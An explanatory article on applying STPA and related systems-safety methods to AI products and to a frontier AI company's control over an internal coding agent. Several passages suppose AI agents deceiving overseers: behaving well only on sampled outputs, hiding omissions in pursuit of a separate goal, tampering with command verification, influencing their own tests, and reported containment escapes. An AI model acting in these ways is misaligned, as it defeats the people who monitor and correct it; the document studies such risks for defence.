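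Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA suits AI partly because it already works for people, who are also hard to see inside and can also deceive. They accept that AI may differ greatly from people in speed and in how far it can scale up deception. Scenario writers must also treat a model's explanations differently from a person's. An investigator can ask a pilot why she acted and compare her answer with her training and procedures. A language model can also give a reason, but that reason is another output of the same network, so the analyst needs separate evidence that it describes what caused the action.

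The framework's main product is a preliminary table of 23 rows. Each row traces a hazard back to a control action, a type of loss scenario, a causal factor, and finally the characteristic of AI behind that factor, such as deception. The hazard is always the placeholder "System safety constraint X not met", which the analyst replaces with a real one. Reading a row from characteristic to hazard shows what harm the characteristic could contribute to. Barrett and colleagues expect this to interest people who work on AI governance.

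The accompanying text describes 16 scenarios. Five concern the control algorithm, six the process model, four the controlled process, and one the actuator and sensor. The prompts below come from the table and the text, and the scenarios apply them to the invented hospital alert, which a safety officer can adjust, retrain or withdraw.

| Part of the loop | Prompt | Scenario for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
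| Control algorithm | People depend on the AI because it is valuable | Missed infections increase, but the hospital has cut its night rounds, so the officer keeps the alert running |
| Control algorithm | People relax a safeguard because no accident has occurred | After six quiet months, the officer stops reviewing missed cases, and nobody notices that an update has made them more common |
| Process model | The AI's objective differs from the intended one, and tests do not separate them | The officer thinks the model detects infection, but it learned to predict which patients doctors would test |
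| Process model | The controller overestimates what the AI can do | The officer extends the alert to a children's ward, where it performs badly |
| Controlled process | The AI optimises only some of the intended goals | A version that writes messages omits the reasons nurses need, because its training rewarded only correct detection |
| Sensor | Feedback is missing | The officer's figures include only patients who had a blood test, so infected patients whom nobody tested do not appear |
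| Delay | A control action takes effect late | The officer orders a lower threshold on Friday, but the IT department installs it a week later |

The prompt about objectives shows most clearly what the table adds for learned systems. Barrett and colleagues call the intended objective X and the one used in training X′. If both lead to the same behaviour in every test, the controller has no evidence of a difference until the system meets a case in which they lead to different behaviour. For the hospital, as for the Dutch sepsis model, that case is a patient whose infection no doctor suspects. The prompt leads the analyst to check whether the test records include any such patients.

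Another prompt is whether the AI acts faster than its overseer can respond. If it does, the overseer has to predict what it will do and set limits in advance, and those predictions may be poor. For example, an agent might send a hundred emails in the minute it takes a reviewer to read the first. The analyst would then look for a sending limit, because the reviewer's veto would come too late.

Some of the other prompts apply to almost any technology. Hospitals can become dependent on a conventional monitor, and updates to any software can arrive late. A few rows give "human error" as the relevant characteristic of AI. By contrast, in one scenario an AI tampers with the system that verifies commands, so that the system treats the AI's real controller as an impostor. An agent with access to that system might be able to do this, but a hospital model that only outputs a risk score could not.

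### An agent that monitors chats

Barrett and colleagues apply the table to a hypothetical intelligence agency. A messaging company gives the agency legal access to the chat groups of people suspected of planning terrorism. An AI agent reads the conversations and flags any in which people plan a bombing, and a human intelligence officer acts on the flags. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. They also compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources.

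The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat. The study's first unsafe control action is that the controller does not withdraw or modify an inadequate agent. "Inadequate" is too vague to specify the context, as STPA requires. A more precise version would be "the controller leaves the agent unchanged while the agent is missing conversations in which people plan an attack".

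The case's control structure lists five things the overseer can do, including updating the agent, adding terms it should flag and ordering extra screening. The list omits withdrawing the agent, the action this entry concerns, although a later passage mentions emergency shutdown. Before asking why the overseer fails to withdraw the agent, an analyst should check that someone has the authority and the means to do so.

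The worked case ends with scenarios and does not turn them into constraints. Following the handbook, an analyst would first invert the unsafe control action into a constraint that the controller must modify or withdraw the agent when the agent misses conversations in which people plan an attack. Each scenario would then suggest something the agency needs in order to meet that constraint, as in the right-hand column below.

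| Scenario from the case | Constraint it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agency depends on the agent and keeps using it despite its mistakes | The agency must keep enough trained staff to monitor the chats without it |
| The controller miscalculates the agent's error rate from the samples | A second person must check the calculation, and the agency must set in advance the rate that requires action |
| Suspects adopt new coded language, and the controller does not realise that the agent's performance has fallen | Intelligence staff must report new terms promptly, and the controller must test the agent on them |
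| Approval and testing delay an update | People must read the affected conversations until the update is installed |
| The agent predicts which outputs the controller will sample and behaves correctly only on those | The agent must have no access to the sampling method, and the controller must check against original chat records that it cannot alter |

These constraints would be useful even if the analyst could not say which scenario was most likely. Choosing a remedy is harder when several scenarios produce the same evidence. Suppose the controller has told the agent to flag every conversation containing a certain term, and a sample shows that it has left some unflagged. The case offers four possible explanations:

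- the agent has found patterns in the data that predict attacks better than the term does;
- flagging the term would produce so many false alarms that staff could not read them all;
- training gave privacy too much weight, so the agent does not flag conversations that would identify people;
- the agent is pursuing a separate goal and manipulating information to hide its omissions.

The controller sees the same missing flags under all four explanations. Forcing the agent to flag the term could increase the danger under the first two, while leaving the agent alone could increase it under the other two.

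The agency could look for evidence that distinguishes between the explanations. If the unflagged conversations prove harmless and the agent catches plots that don't use the term, the first explanation becomes more plausible. If the agent flags the term once more staff are available, overload is a better explanation. If the omissions cluster in conversations that reveal names, the agency should examine the privacy training. A much higher error rate in a secret sample than in the ordinary one would point to concealment. The prompt table helps an analyst list the explanations, but the analyst has to devise these tests.

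### Gradual degradation

Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, note that a control loop can become inadequate long before anyone is harmed. People grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, and their understanding of a system becomes outdated as the system changes. These weaknesses accumulate unnoticed until an event exposes several at once. The same process can affect the management of a whole company.

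Suppose the chat agent leaves 10,000 conversations unflagged each week, and the controller reads a random sample of 200. In January, suspects plan an attack in one of the unflagged conversations each week, so the chance that the sample includes it is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The controller finds nothing for months and so reduces the sample to 50. In September, the suspects adopt a new code, and the agent begins to miss four such conversations a week. The chance of finding at least one is now about 4 × 50 in 10,000, which is again 2%.

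The agent is missing four times as many threats as in January, but the controller finds them no more often because sampling has fallen. If an attack follows, the agency may just add the new code words to the agent's instructions and close the case. That would leave in place both the smaller sample and the process that let someone reduce it without review. Barrett and colleagues, again following Leveson, warn against addressing only the event that triggered the loss.

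They recommend regular audits to look for such weaknesses and a formal review of every change to the system. The results can serve as weak signals before an accident, and so can the discovery that nobody has been doing audits. In this example, a review would have shown that the controller could detect almost nothing with a sample of 50. It did nearly as badly with a sample of 200.

Planting test conversations would be a better check. If staff added 20 a week in the new code, an agent that missed four in five would miss about 16, and the problem would be obvious within a week. Test conversations in the old code would not reveal the problem, so the agency would have to keep updating them. It would also need to make them hard to distinguish from real ones, in case the agent behaved differently when it detected a test.

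### Explanations and places to look

Barrett and colleagues' framework does not yet address systems with several AI agents, systems that recursively improve themselves or modify their own training or architecture, or systems without a single controller. They do not claim to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match the intended ones, and they do not try to answer whether developers should train more capable models. They write that whether the framework could apply to a superintelligent system is an open question, and that there can be no evidence on it yet. They suggest that if such a system proved uncontrollable, modelling it could still help designers understand that they should not build it.

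Misalignment nevertheless appears throughout their prompts as a cause. Several prompts count it as a flaw in the human controller's process model, where the controller thinks the AI is pursuing X but training has produced a system that pursues Y. This describes the controller's mistake reasonably well, but by the handbook's standard the scenario is unfinished because it does not explain why training produced Y or why the tests failed to reveal it. "Deception" has the same weakness when it is the last entry in a row, because it identifies a concern without showing an engineer what to change.

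The prompts about people lead to fuller explanations than those about the network. An analyst who starts from "people depend on the AI" can interview the hospital's managers, check the staffing records and discover that the managers cut the night rounds. The cut explains why the officer kept a failing alert in service, and the hospital can reverse it. For causes inside the network, the same table yields only a hypothesis, which engineers must test by changing the data, the objective or the conditions. Barrett and colleagues mention mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, as a more direct way to probe an AI, but consider it better suited to development than to operation.

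There is little evidence so far on how much the prompts help. Barrett and colleagues report that their framework was straightforward to apply and that many of its rows fitted the chat case. But they wrote the table themselves, the agency was invented, and nobody analysed the same case without the prompts. They did not compare their framework with any other, and they do not claim that it is the best or that it will find every hazard.

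Analysts may also stop when they reach the table's last row. Thomas labels his own example causes "not a checklist", probably for this reason. Nor can a table used in the later steps supply a loss that the first step left out. In the chat case, the only listed loss is a bomb exploding, so the analysis barely covers innocent people in the monitored groups whom the agent might wrongly flag. They appear briefly in one row of the results, as "people impacted by false alarms". To protect them properly, the analyst would have to return to the first step and add a loss.

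## From hazards to enforceable rules in language model applications

Each safety constraint that STPA produces needs something to enforce it. For the train doors, a programmer can turn "must not open while the train is moving" into a line of code. Developers who build a product on a language model can write a constraint into the model's instructions, but the model may not always follow it, so they need another part of the product to enforce it.

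*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) deals with agents that overlook safety constraints from earlier in a conversation. Its system stores each constraint and reminds the model when a later task makes it relevant. According to the paper, reminders make unsafe proposals less likely but do not eliminate them, so the system also checks safety-critical actions before the agent carries them out.

If the check is itself a language model, some errors will still get through. Suppose a screening model catches 99% of attempts to extract private data, and an attacker tries 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

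$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) compare agents with people in safety-critical jobs. Safety engineers train people but still expect mistakes, so they design the surrounding system to tolerate them. Bellay and colleagues suggest doing the same for agents, for example by giving them tools that accept only a narrow range of commands and check whether the values are reasonable. The paper is a position paper and does not test these ideas.

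### Adding a controller around the model

Yining Hong, Christopher Timperley and Christian Kästner argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that any product with a machine learning component needs a hazard analysis before release. Developers seldom do one, partly because the established methods are slow and depend on experienced safety engineers. The paper proposes a modified STPA in which a language model drafts part of the analysis and people review the critical steps.

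The analyst first lists the stakeholders a product affects, works out what each could lose, and looks for system behaviour that could cause those losses. A hazard is then a reason to add a controller or change an existing one.

The paper's example is a system that recommends trails. One hazard, invented here for illustration, is that it recommends a trail closed by a flood. The constraint is that it must not recommend closed trails, but a model trained before the flood has no information about the closure. The developers could add a small program that receives closure notices from the park authority and removes closed trails from the model's suggestions. In STPA terms, this program is a new controller. The notices are its feedback, its list of closed trails is its process model, and removing a suggestion is its control action.

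The analyst also has to examine the new controller. It might remove an open trail, or work from an old list because the park office posts no notices at weekends. If no program can make the decision, the new controller may have to be a person.

For the trail system, the analysis listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The PHASE guideline recommends no more than ten losses. Merging similar hazards reduced their number to 50. A long list is less likely to leave something out, but no team can design controls for 1,159 hazards. Merging makes the work manageable but can hide differences that matter to the design. For example, recommending a flooded trail and recommending one closed for nesting birds might both become "recommends a closed trail", although the two closure notices come from different offices.

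Hong, Timperley and Kästner conclude that developers could anticipate many problems that seem unforeseeable. The example is weak evidence for this, because a list of 1,159 hazards will probably include ones that resemble most later incidents. A better test would be whether developers picked out the right hazard and added a control for it before the incident.

### From a private appointment to a rule

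*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong, Kästner and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents. It describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

In their example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to 1 pm the next day. It clashes with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the medical appointment. No attacker was involved, and this is another accident in which each tool worked as designed.

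Doshi and colleagues begin by deriving losses from what people value. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another is a delay in learning about the change. The hazard that could lead to the first loss is that the system sends someone information they are not entitled to see.

Doshi and colleagues then move to requirements without working through the four types of unsafe control action. Applying the types to the email tool shows what that step would add.

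| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does not provide the action | The agent moves a meeting and does not email the other attendees | After each change, the agent must email every attendee |
| Provides the action | The agent emails Bob details of an appointment he is not attending | Block any email that contains information private to its recipient |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent announces the new time before the calendar has accepted it | Allow the email only after the calendar confirms the change |
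| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single email | None |

The rules about missing emails and private details correspond to the paper's two rules, but the rule about order corresponds to neither. Doshi and colleagues require an email to every attendee directly after each call to the tool that changes an event. As written, their requirement does not stop the agent from announcing a change it never made. It would also require an email even if the calendar rejected the change.

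Their privacy rule treats the details of every event as private to people who are not attending it. Any text that the agent derives from private information must be at least as private as its sources. If $R(d)$ is the set of people allowed to see an item $d$, an email that draws on both events has the readers

$$R(\text{email}) = R(\text{meeting}) \cap R(\text{appointment}) = \{\text{user}, \text{Bob}\} \cap \{\text{user}\} = \{\text{user}\}.$$

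Bob is not in the final set of permitted readers, so a program outside the agent blocks the email. The program only compares the recipient with that set, so it does not need to recognise that the appointment is embarrassing.

A language model normally receives the results of all its earlier tool calls as one long text, so anything it writes may draw on the medical appointment. A strict program would therefore block even a harmless email to Bob. One solution is to hide the appointment from the model while it writes the email. The meeting moved because of the appointment, so the new time also depends on it. But the user has already approved 3 pm, and the developers could treat that approval as permission to share the time.

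Doshi and colleagues sort their rules into four tiers:

- a *blocklist* of actions that the program always refuses, such as sending private data by email;
- a *mustlist* of required actions, such as notifying each attendee after a change;
- an *allowlist* of actions that need no approval, such as the first notice to each attendee;
- *confirmation* for uncertain or high-stakes actions, such as including private information in an email.

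The last tier has to stay small, because people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. The aim is to interrupt the user only when the decision could lead to a real loss.

The mustlist is harder to enforce than the blocklist because a program that intercepts tool calls can stop a bad email but cannot make the model write a required one. The program could block every other call until the agent has notified the attendees, or send a standard notice itself.

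### Labels on tools and data

These rules work only if the program can identify which information is private and which tools send information out. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools. MCP has only a few optional annotations, and its guidance is that developers should treat tools as untrusted.

Doshi and colleagues would require structured labels for every tool. The labels would cover at least the tool's capabilities (for example, whether it only reads data or can also change it), the confidentiality of the data it returns, and whether anyone has verified that data. A label can also be "unsure". The program could block private data from reaching any tool that writes to an outside service, and prompt the user when a label leaves unclear whether something is personal information.

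The protection depends on the labels being correct. Bellay and colleagues give the extreme example of a tool labeled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. A company can check the tools it writes itself, but an agent that picks tools from an open market needs some other reason to trust their descriptions. Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring certification.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), which describes a different system for controlling data flows, identifies writing the labels as the main burden of setting rules. It also points out that limiting the data in a request does not show whether anyone wants the request carried out. A command to delete a file may carry no private data, so developers need separate rules about actions.

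### What the calendar study demonstrated

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a formal model, not on a working agent. They described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a logic-based language, and used its analyser to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email when there were no rules, but found none once the rules and confirmation steps were added. Safe sequences remained possible, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants.

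This shows that the rules are consistent with each other and do not block everything. It does not rule out leaks that need more steps than the search allowed or that start with a wrong label. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the program that would intercept an agent's calls. They also plan to measure how many risky interactions the rules cover, how often users get tired of notifications, and how much usefulness the agent loses.

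Other researchers have built systems that enforce similar rules, though they did not derive the rules from an STPA. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes several, including Fides and CaMeL. Fides tracks confidentiality labels while the agent plans. CaMeL works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot change them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can block a combination of actions that are each acceptable alone, such as reading sensitive local files and then contacting an unauthorised network address.

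Enforcement at the boundary between a model and its tools is therefore practical, and STPA is more useful for deciding what to enforce. According to Doshi and colleagues, most research on controlling agents' data flows focuses on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. An analyst who considers only attackers has little reason to write a rule about notifying attendees, but an analyst using STPA would derive that rule from what the attendees could lose.

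### An email that breaks no rule

Suppose the agent moves the meeting correctly and then writes to Bob: "We're now meeting at 3. It's only a catch-up, so feel free to skip it." But the user needs Bob to approve a budget. Bob skips the meeting, and the project is delayed by a week.

The email went to the right person after the calendar change and contained nothing private, so every rule in the table allowed it. The analyst can easily write the missing constraint, "the agent must not mislead an attendee about a meeting's purpose", but a program cannot check it from labels or the order of tool calls.

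In this case the developers can eliminate the problem by removing the free text. The agent could fill in a template that contains only the meeting's title, time and place, and a program could compare each value with the calendar. But the agent could then no longer explain the change or negotiate a better time, which was a reason for using a language model.

A chatbot that answers customers' questions cannot avoid free text so easily. MITRE (2024), an American research organisation, reports that Air Canada had to refund a passenger its chatbot had misinformed. The airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that a customer should not be expected to know which parts of the site were more accurate.

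To block such an answer, a program would have to interpret the airline's policy, the passenger's situation and the chatbot's wording. As with the hospital alert, a program that could do this reliably would make the model unnecessary.

The airline could reduce the risk by displaying the relevant policy next to each answer, although the chatbot might select the wrong passage. The airline could also use a second model to check the first, but both may make the same mistake. In its summary of a report on systems of several language models, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists shared blind spots and repeated mistakes among the failure modes.

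### How other studies deal with wrong answers

Analysts of other language model products have also found that wrong answers are a serious hazard, and have mostly responded with tests and training. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) applied STPA to assistants that search a collection of documents and pass the relevant passages to a language model. They combined STPA with published work on the risks of generative AI to derive six general hazard scenarios, then rated these for a fictional company whose staff use such an assistant to study competitors.

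| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity for the company |
|---|---|---|
| A poor answer goes undetected | High | High |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate |
| Users rely on the assistant too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
| A user cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High |
| Someone uses the assistant for an unauthorised purpose | Low | Moderate |
| A harmless question produces unacceptable content | Low | Low |

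Access controls can enforce some limits on unauthorised use. Undetected poor answers are the only scenario rated high on both scales. For this scenario, Charnetzki and Pomales recommend testing whether users notice errors and measuring how often answers are correct and faithful to the retrieved passages. These tests can help a company decide whether to release the assistant or which tasks to allow, but they cannot stop a wrong answer after release. The ratings apply only to the fictional company, and the scenarios might rank differently for a public chatbot that held sensitive records.

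*Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025) uses STPA to study engineers who use language models in safety work. It proposes validation practices and training for the engineers and calls for research on whether these measures work in practice. *Applying System Safety Engineering and Risk Management to LLM-based applications* (2025), a smaller student project, analyses a chat app that finds errors in pupils' maths. The team turned loss scenarios into requirements and began writing tests for them.

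The same difficulty arises in medicine when software explains its advice. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* treats both the clinician and the diagnostic software as controllers, though the software need not be a language model. Its loss scenarios include misleading explanations and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Bellay and colleagues describe a related danger, that an agent may recommend a treatment without giving its success rate and so seem more authoritative than it should. An interface could block recommendations that lack a success rate, but it could not check whether the rate was right for the patient.

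Developers can still enforce rules about how a product handles free text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write safety analyses. The tool's controllers include the model, a layer of validation checks, a gate that controls the export of reports, and an engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. The analysis led to 21 principles and eight more, each with a specific place in the code that enforces it. The export gate can hold back a report with unresolved errors regardless of its text, but it will let through a report that omits a hazard if the validation checks do not detect the omission.

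Analysts can also miss hazards that they could have written a rule for. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise in which defenders used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, to choose protections for a group of surveillance drones directed by an AI agent. The attackers devised 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly. A policy that allowed only tool calls on an approved list might stop some unexpected attacks on an agent, but it would also refuse harmless requests that its developers had not thought of. It would not stop an attack that used only approved calls.

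## Analysing a frontier AI company as a control system

Someone has to write an agent's list of approved tool calls, decide when to extend it, and stop the agent if the list is too permissive. At a frontier developer, the agent may be working on the company's own code, including the programs that train and monitor later models. An analyst has to include both the company and the agent in the control structure diagram to find out whether people can keep control of the agent.

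*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś, June 2026) analyses a frontier AI company as a control system, using the case of a coding agent that the company uses internally. The paper defines *loss of control* as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar definition, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but it does not mention time. By the paper's definition, though not necessarily by OpenAI's, a company has lost control if it needs an hour to stop an agent that can do serious harm in ten minutes.

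### A company assembled from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a developer's internal records, so they modelled a generic company from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. The company documents include *safety frameworks*, in which a developer sets out how it will manage severe risks, and *system cards*, which describe a model and its test results.

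The generic company uses automated monitors to read the agent's sessions, and people examine a small share of them in depth. Staff review the agent's code before merging it into the shared codebase, and they normally have to approve any command outside an agreed list. At least some agents run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The analysis covers what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

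A composite company may combine safeguards that no real company has in full, and it may have gaps that a particular company has already closed. Carlucci and colleagues therefore present their results as examples of what the methods can find, not as claims about any developer.

The researchers considered but rejected estimating the probability of losing control, because there have been no catastrophic cases to count and there is no agreed way to divide one into steps. They instead chose three qualitative methods: one to look for gaps in a company's published plans, STPA to look for ways its controls could become unsafe, and a third to look for ways ordinary work could weaken those controls over time.

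### Control actions without a controller

Fleming's 2015 MIT thesis sets out Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for analysing systems that exist only as a plan. The analyst starts from a *concept of operations*, a document describing who will run the system, what they may do and what information they will receive. They then check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers can coordinate.

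AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources. Each row records a control relationship, with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. When the sources did not supply one of these, Carlucci and colleagues usually wrote "absent" instead of guessing. The document has 21 rows and 15 controllers, of which five are AI programs, four are pieces of infrastructure and six are human roles.

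| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Human code reviewer | Approve or reject a change before it joins the shared codebase | The change, an AI reviewer's output and test results |
| Executive safety officer | Allow temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete | Absent |
| Absent | Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access | Absent |
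| Absent | Pause, restrict or reroute use of a model if confidence in it falls | Absent |

The analysis produced about 50 findings, which the paper summarises without listing them all. The published documents contain a lot about day-to-day enforcement, such as monitoring and code review, but much less about who sets the policies and who coordinates the controllers. Findings at the enforcement level mostly concern quantity, for example whether human reviewers can keep up with the number of code changes.

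Four control actions have no named executor. The two in the table are maintaining the access policy and pausing or restricting a model. The other two are assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, with quarterly summaries, and reporting safety incidents to the regulator. SB 53 requires the summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to find out who is responsible for them.

A related gap is that the sources describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and sandboxes, but not who writes the policy that each one enforces. Suppose a company grants its agent three extra permissions a week, each for a good reason. After a year the agent has 156 more permissions, and although someone approved each one, nobody was responsible for deciding whether the agent should have them all.

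Carlucci and colleagues also found that the safety officer has explicit authority to widen deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit, but that the sources name nobody with matching authority to narrow it. One row of their table partly contradicts this, giving the safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" capability levels, training intensity and deployment scope. The safety officer can therefore restrict a deployment when making a scaling decision, but the sources do not identify who can pull back a model that is already in use and has begun to cause concern.

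Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have internal owners for all these tasks. Their method includes a second pass that compares the requirements with evidence such as operational research, whistleblower accounts and investigative reporting. Each requirement then counts as evidenced, violated or unknown, and each unknown becomes a request for disclosure. The paper does not report how many requirements fell into each group, so readers can't tell how often the evidence indicated a real failure.

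### Who can pause a model

One of the paper's sources already contained part of the answer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can also ask for further evaluation or stronger protection before a deployment. This procedure suits decisions that allow time for deliberation, but when a running model does something alarming, someone must be able to act within minutes.

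OpenAI became more specific about such cases when it announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August 2026. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system pages the safety, security and research teams when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default, and the teams do not have to prove that something is wrong first.

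The rule pages three teams at once and does not single out a person. This could lead to one of the loss scenarios in the study by Carlucci and colleagues, in which each controller assumes another is dealing with the problem. The OpenAI post also does not specify who settles a disagreement between the teams, who may restart the activity, or who decided on the two-week pause.

OpenAI paused training again in September and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). This condition does not specify who judges whether the company has met it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, guidelines that OpenAI proposed on 29 September include an alert to an on-call person and an automatic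 pause of the affected run.

By November, the company had added a formal check between stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board committee may oversee them. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The company still has to decide who may give that order.

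These documents are clearer about which teams should stop a suspicious run than about who may withdraw a whole model from internal use. They also come from only one of the three companies behind the composite, so they can't show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind has closed the same gap.

### A stop command that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues had to assume for their STPA that someone can stop the coding agent. The three controllers in their control structure are a group called Safety and Security Oversight, a software engineer, and the agent. The main controlled process is the company's codebase. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The oversight group can also stop it, or replace its output with a response from a more trusted model. The agent can write code and run commands.

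The analysis starts from six losses to the developer: intellectual property, ethical or safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its infrastructure or code. Carlucci and colleagues leave harm to society to a higher-level analysis, which keeps the system boundary clear. But if the agent damaged a hospital's computers, this analysis would count the harm to patients only through its effects on the developer, such as lawsuits or bad publicity.

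They then identify eight hazards:

- the agent has more permissions than its task requires;
- the company adopts the agent's output without an effective independent check;
- only automated components filter critical monitoring data before a person sees it;
- the safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy;
- the agent's task goes beyond what the company has validated it to do;
- the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene;
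- the agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it;
- the company depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or rollback.

Each hazard has one constraint to prevent it, one to detect and correct it, and one to recover after a loss. For the hazard about speed, oversight must normally be faster than the agent. If it isn't, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output. After a loss, the company must halt the agent, audit everything it did while oversight lagged behind, and change the design before restarting the agent.

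The three controllers have seven control actions, from which the team derived 22 unsafe control actions. One is that the oversight group stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The table gives the four causes that Carlucci and colleagues link to this unsafe control action, with invented examples and a possible constraint for each.

| Cause | Example | Possible constraint |
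|---|---|---|
| The decision procedure is slow | The duty officer recognises the danger but has to wait for a manager's approval | The duty officer may stop the agent alone and explain afterwards |
| Feedback is late or missing | The monitor flags the session, but the alert waits in a queue | Severe alerts must go ahead of all others |
| There is too much feedback | The alert arrives among hundreds of routine ones | Severe alerts must go to a separate channel with someone always on duty |
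| Automated systems have already passed on the output | A program puts the agent's code into service before anyone stops the agent | The program must hold the agent's code until someone has checked it |

To see how these causes combine, suppose the agent submits a harmful change at 2:00 pm. The alert reaches the duty officer at 2:30, and a manager approves the shutdown at 2:50. The agent stops a minute later, but an automated program put the change into service at 2:15. The stop command is in time only if

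$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Here the left side is 30 + 20 + 1 = 51 minutes and the right side is 15. Letting the duty officer act alone reduces the total to 31 minutes, and cutting detection to five minutes but keeping the manager's approval reduces it to 26. Neither is fast enough, so the company would have to do both, which would reduce the total to six minutes, or hold every change for an hour before it goes into service. Holding changes is simpler, but it would also delay urgent repairs by an hour. As with the Mars lander, every part could meet its own specification and the company would still act too late.

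The paper's links between hazards, actions and causes are incomplete. It links the late stop to three hazards, but not to the one that fits best, the agent working faster than its overseers. It links broken control paths to a stop command that never takes effect, but not to a late stop, so an engineer who followed only the links listed for a late stop would miss this cause. A broken control path caused the main delay in OpenAI's incident of 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a person acknowledged the alert within about 18 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

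Many of the causes are also general, like some of the prompts in Barrett and colleagues' table. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and condensed them into 35 types.

### Checks that weaken together

STPA begins with control actions that could be unsafe. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, is instead used to examine how small variations in normal work could combine to cause harm, even when no single step fails.

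An analyst using FRAM divides the work into activities called *functions*. Each function has an output and may have inputs, preconditions, resources, controls and time limits. Two functions are *coupled* when one uses what the other produces. The analyst looks at how much each output normally varies and follows the couplings to see where the variations combine.

Carlucci and colleagues used six functions. In four of them, a developer assigns work to the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether to accept the code, and monitors assess the agent's sessions. The other two provide the computing infrastructure and set the company's policies. Most of the variation comes together at code review, which depends on the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review policy and the monitor's risk score. Monitoring takes place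 after a session ends, so the risk score may arrive after the reviewers have decided.

The team kept four patterns. In *correlated control drift*, the same pressures gradually loosen several safeguards together. Staff add permission exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the number of code changes grows.

Pressure that weakens every check at once is dangerous because the miss rates multiply. Suppose the developer, the reviewer and the monitor each miss 10% of harmful changes, and their errors are independent. All three then miss one harmful change in 1,000 (0.1³). If pressure to work faster raises each miss rate to 20%, all three miss eight in 1,000. If the agent also submits twice as many harmful changes, 16 times as many get through, though each team would see only that its own miss rate had doubled.

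In the second pattern, safeguards suddenly fall behind because a company installs a new model but keeps monitors that it calibrated for the old one. In the third, *codebase saturation*, the agent's work gradually becomes the standard for judging its later work. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, the company accepts them into the codebase, and the agent uses that codebase as context for its next task. If the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly, its tests may eventually define the mistake as correct behaviour.

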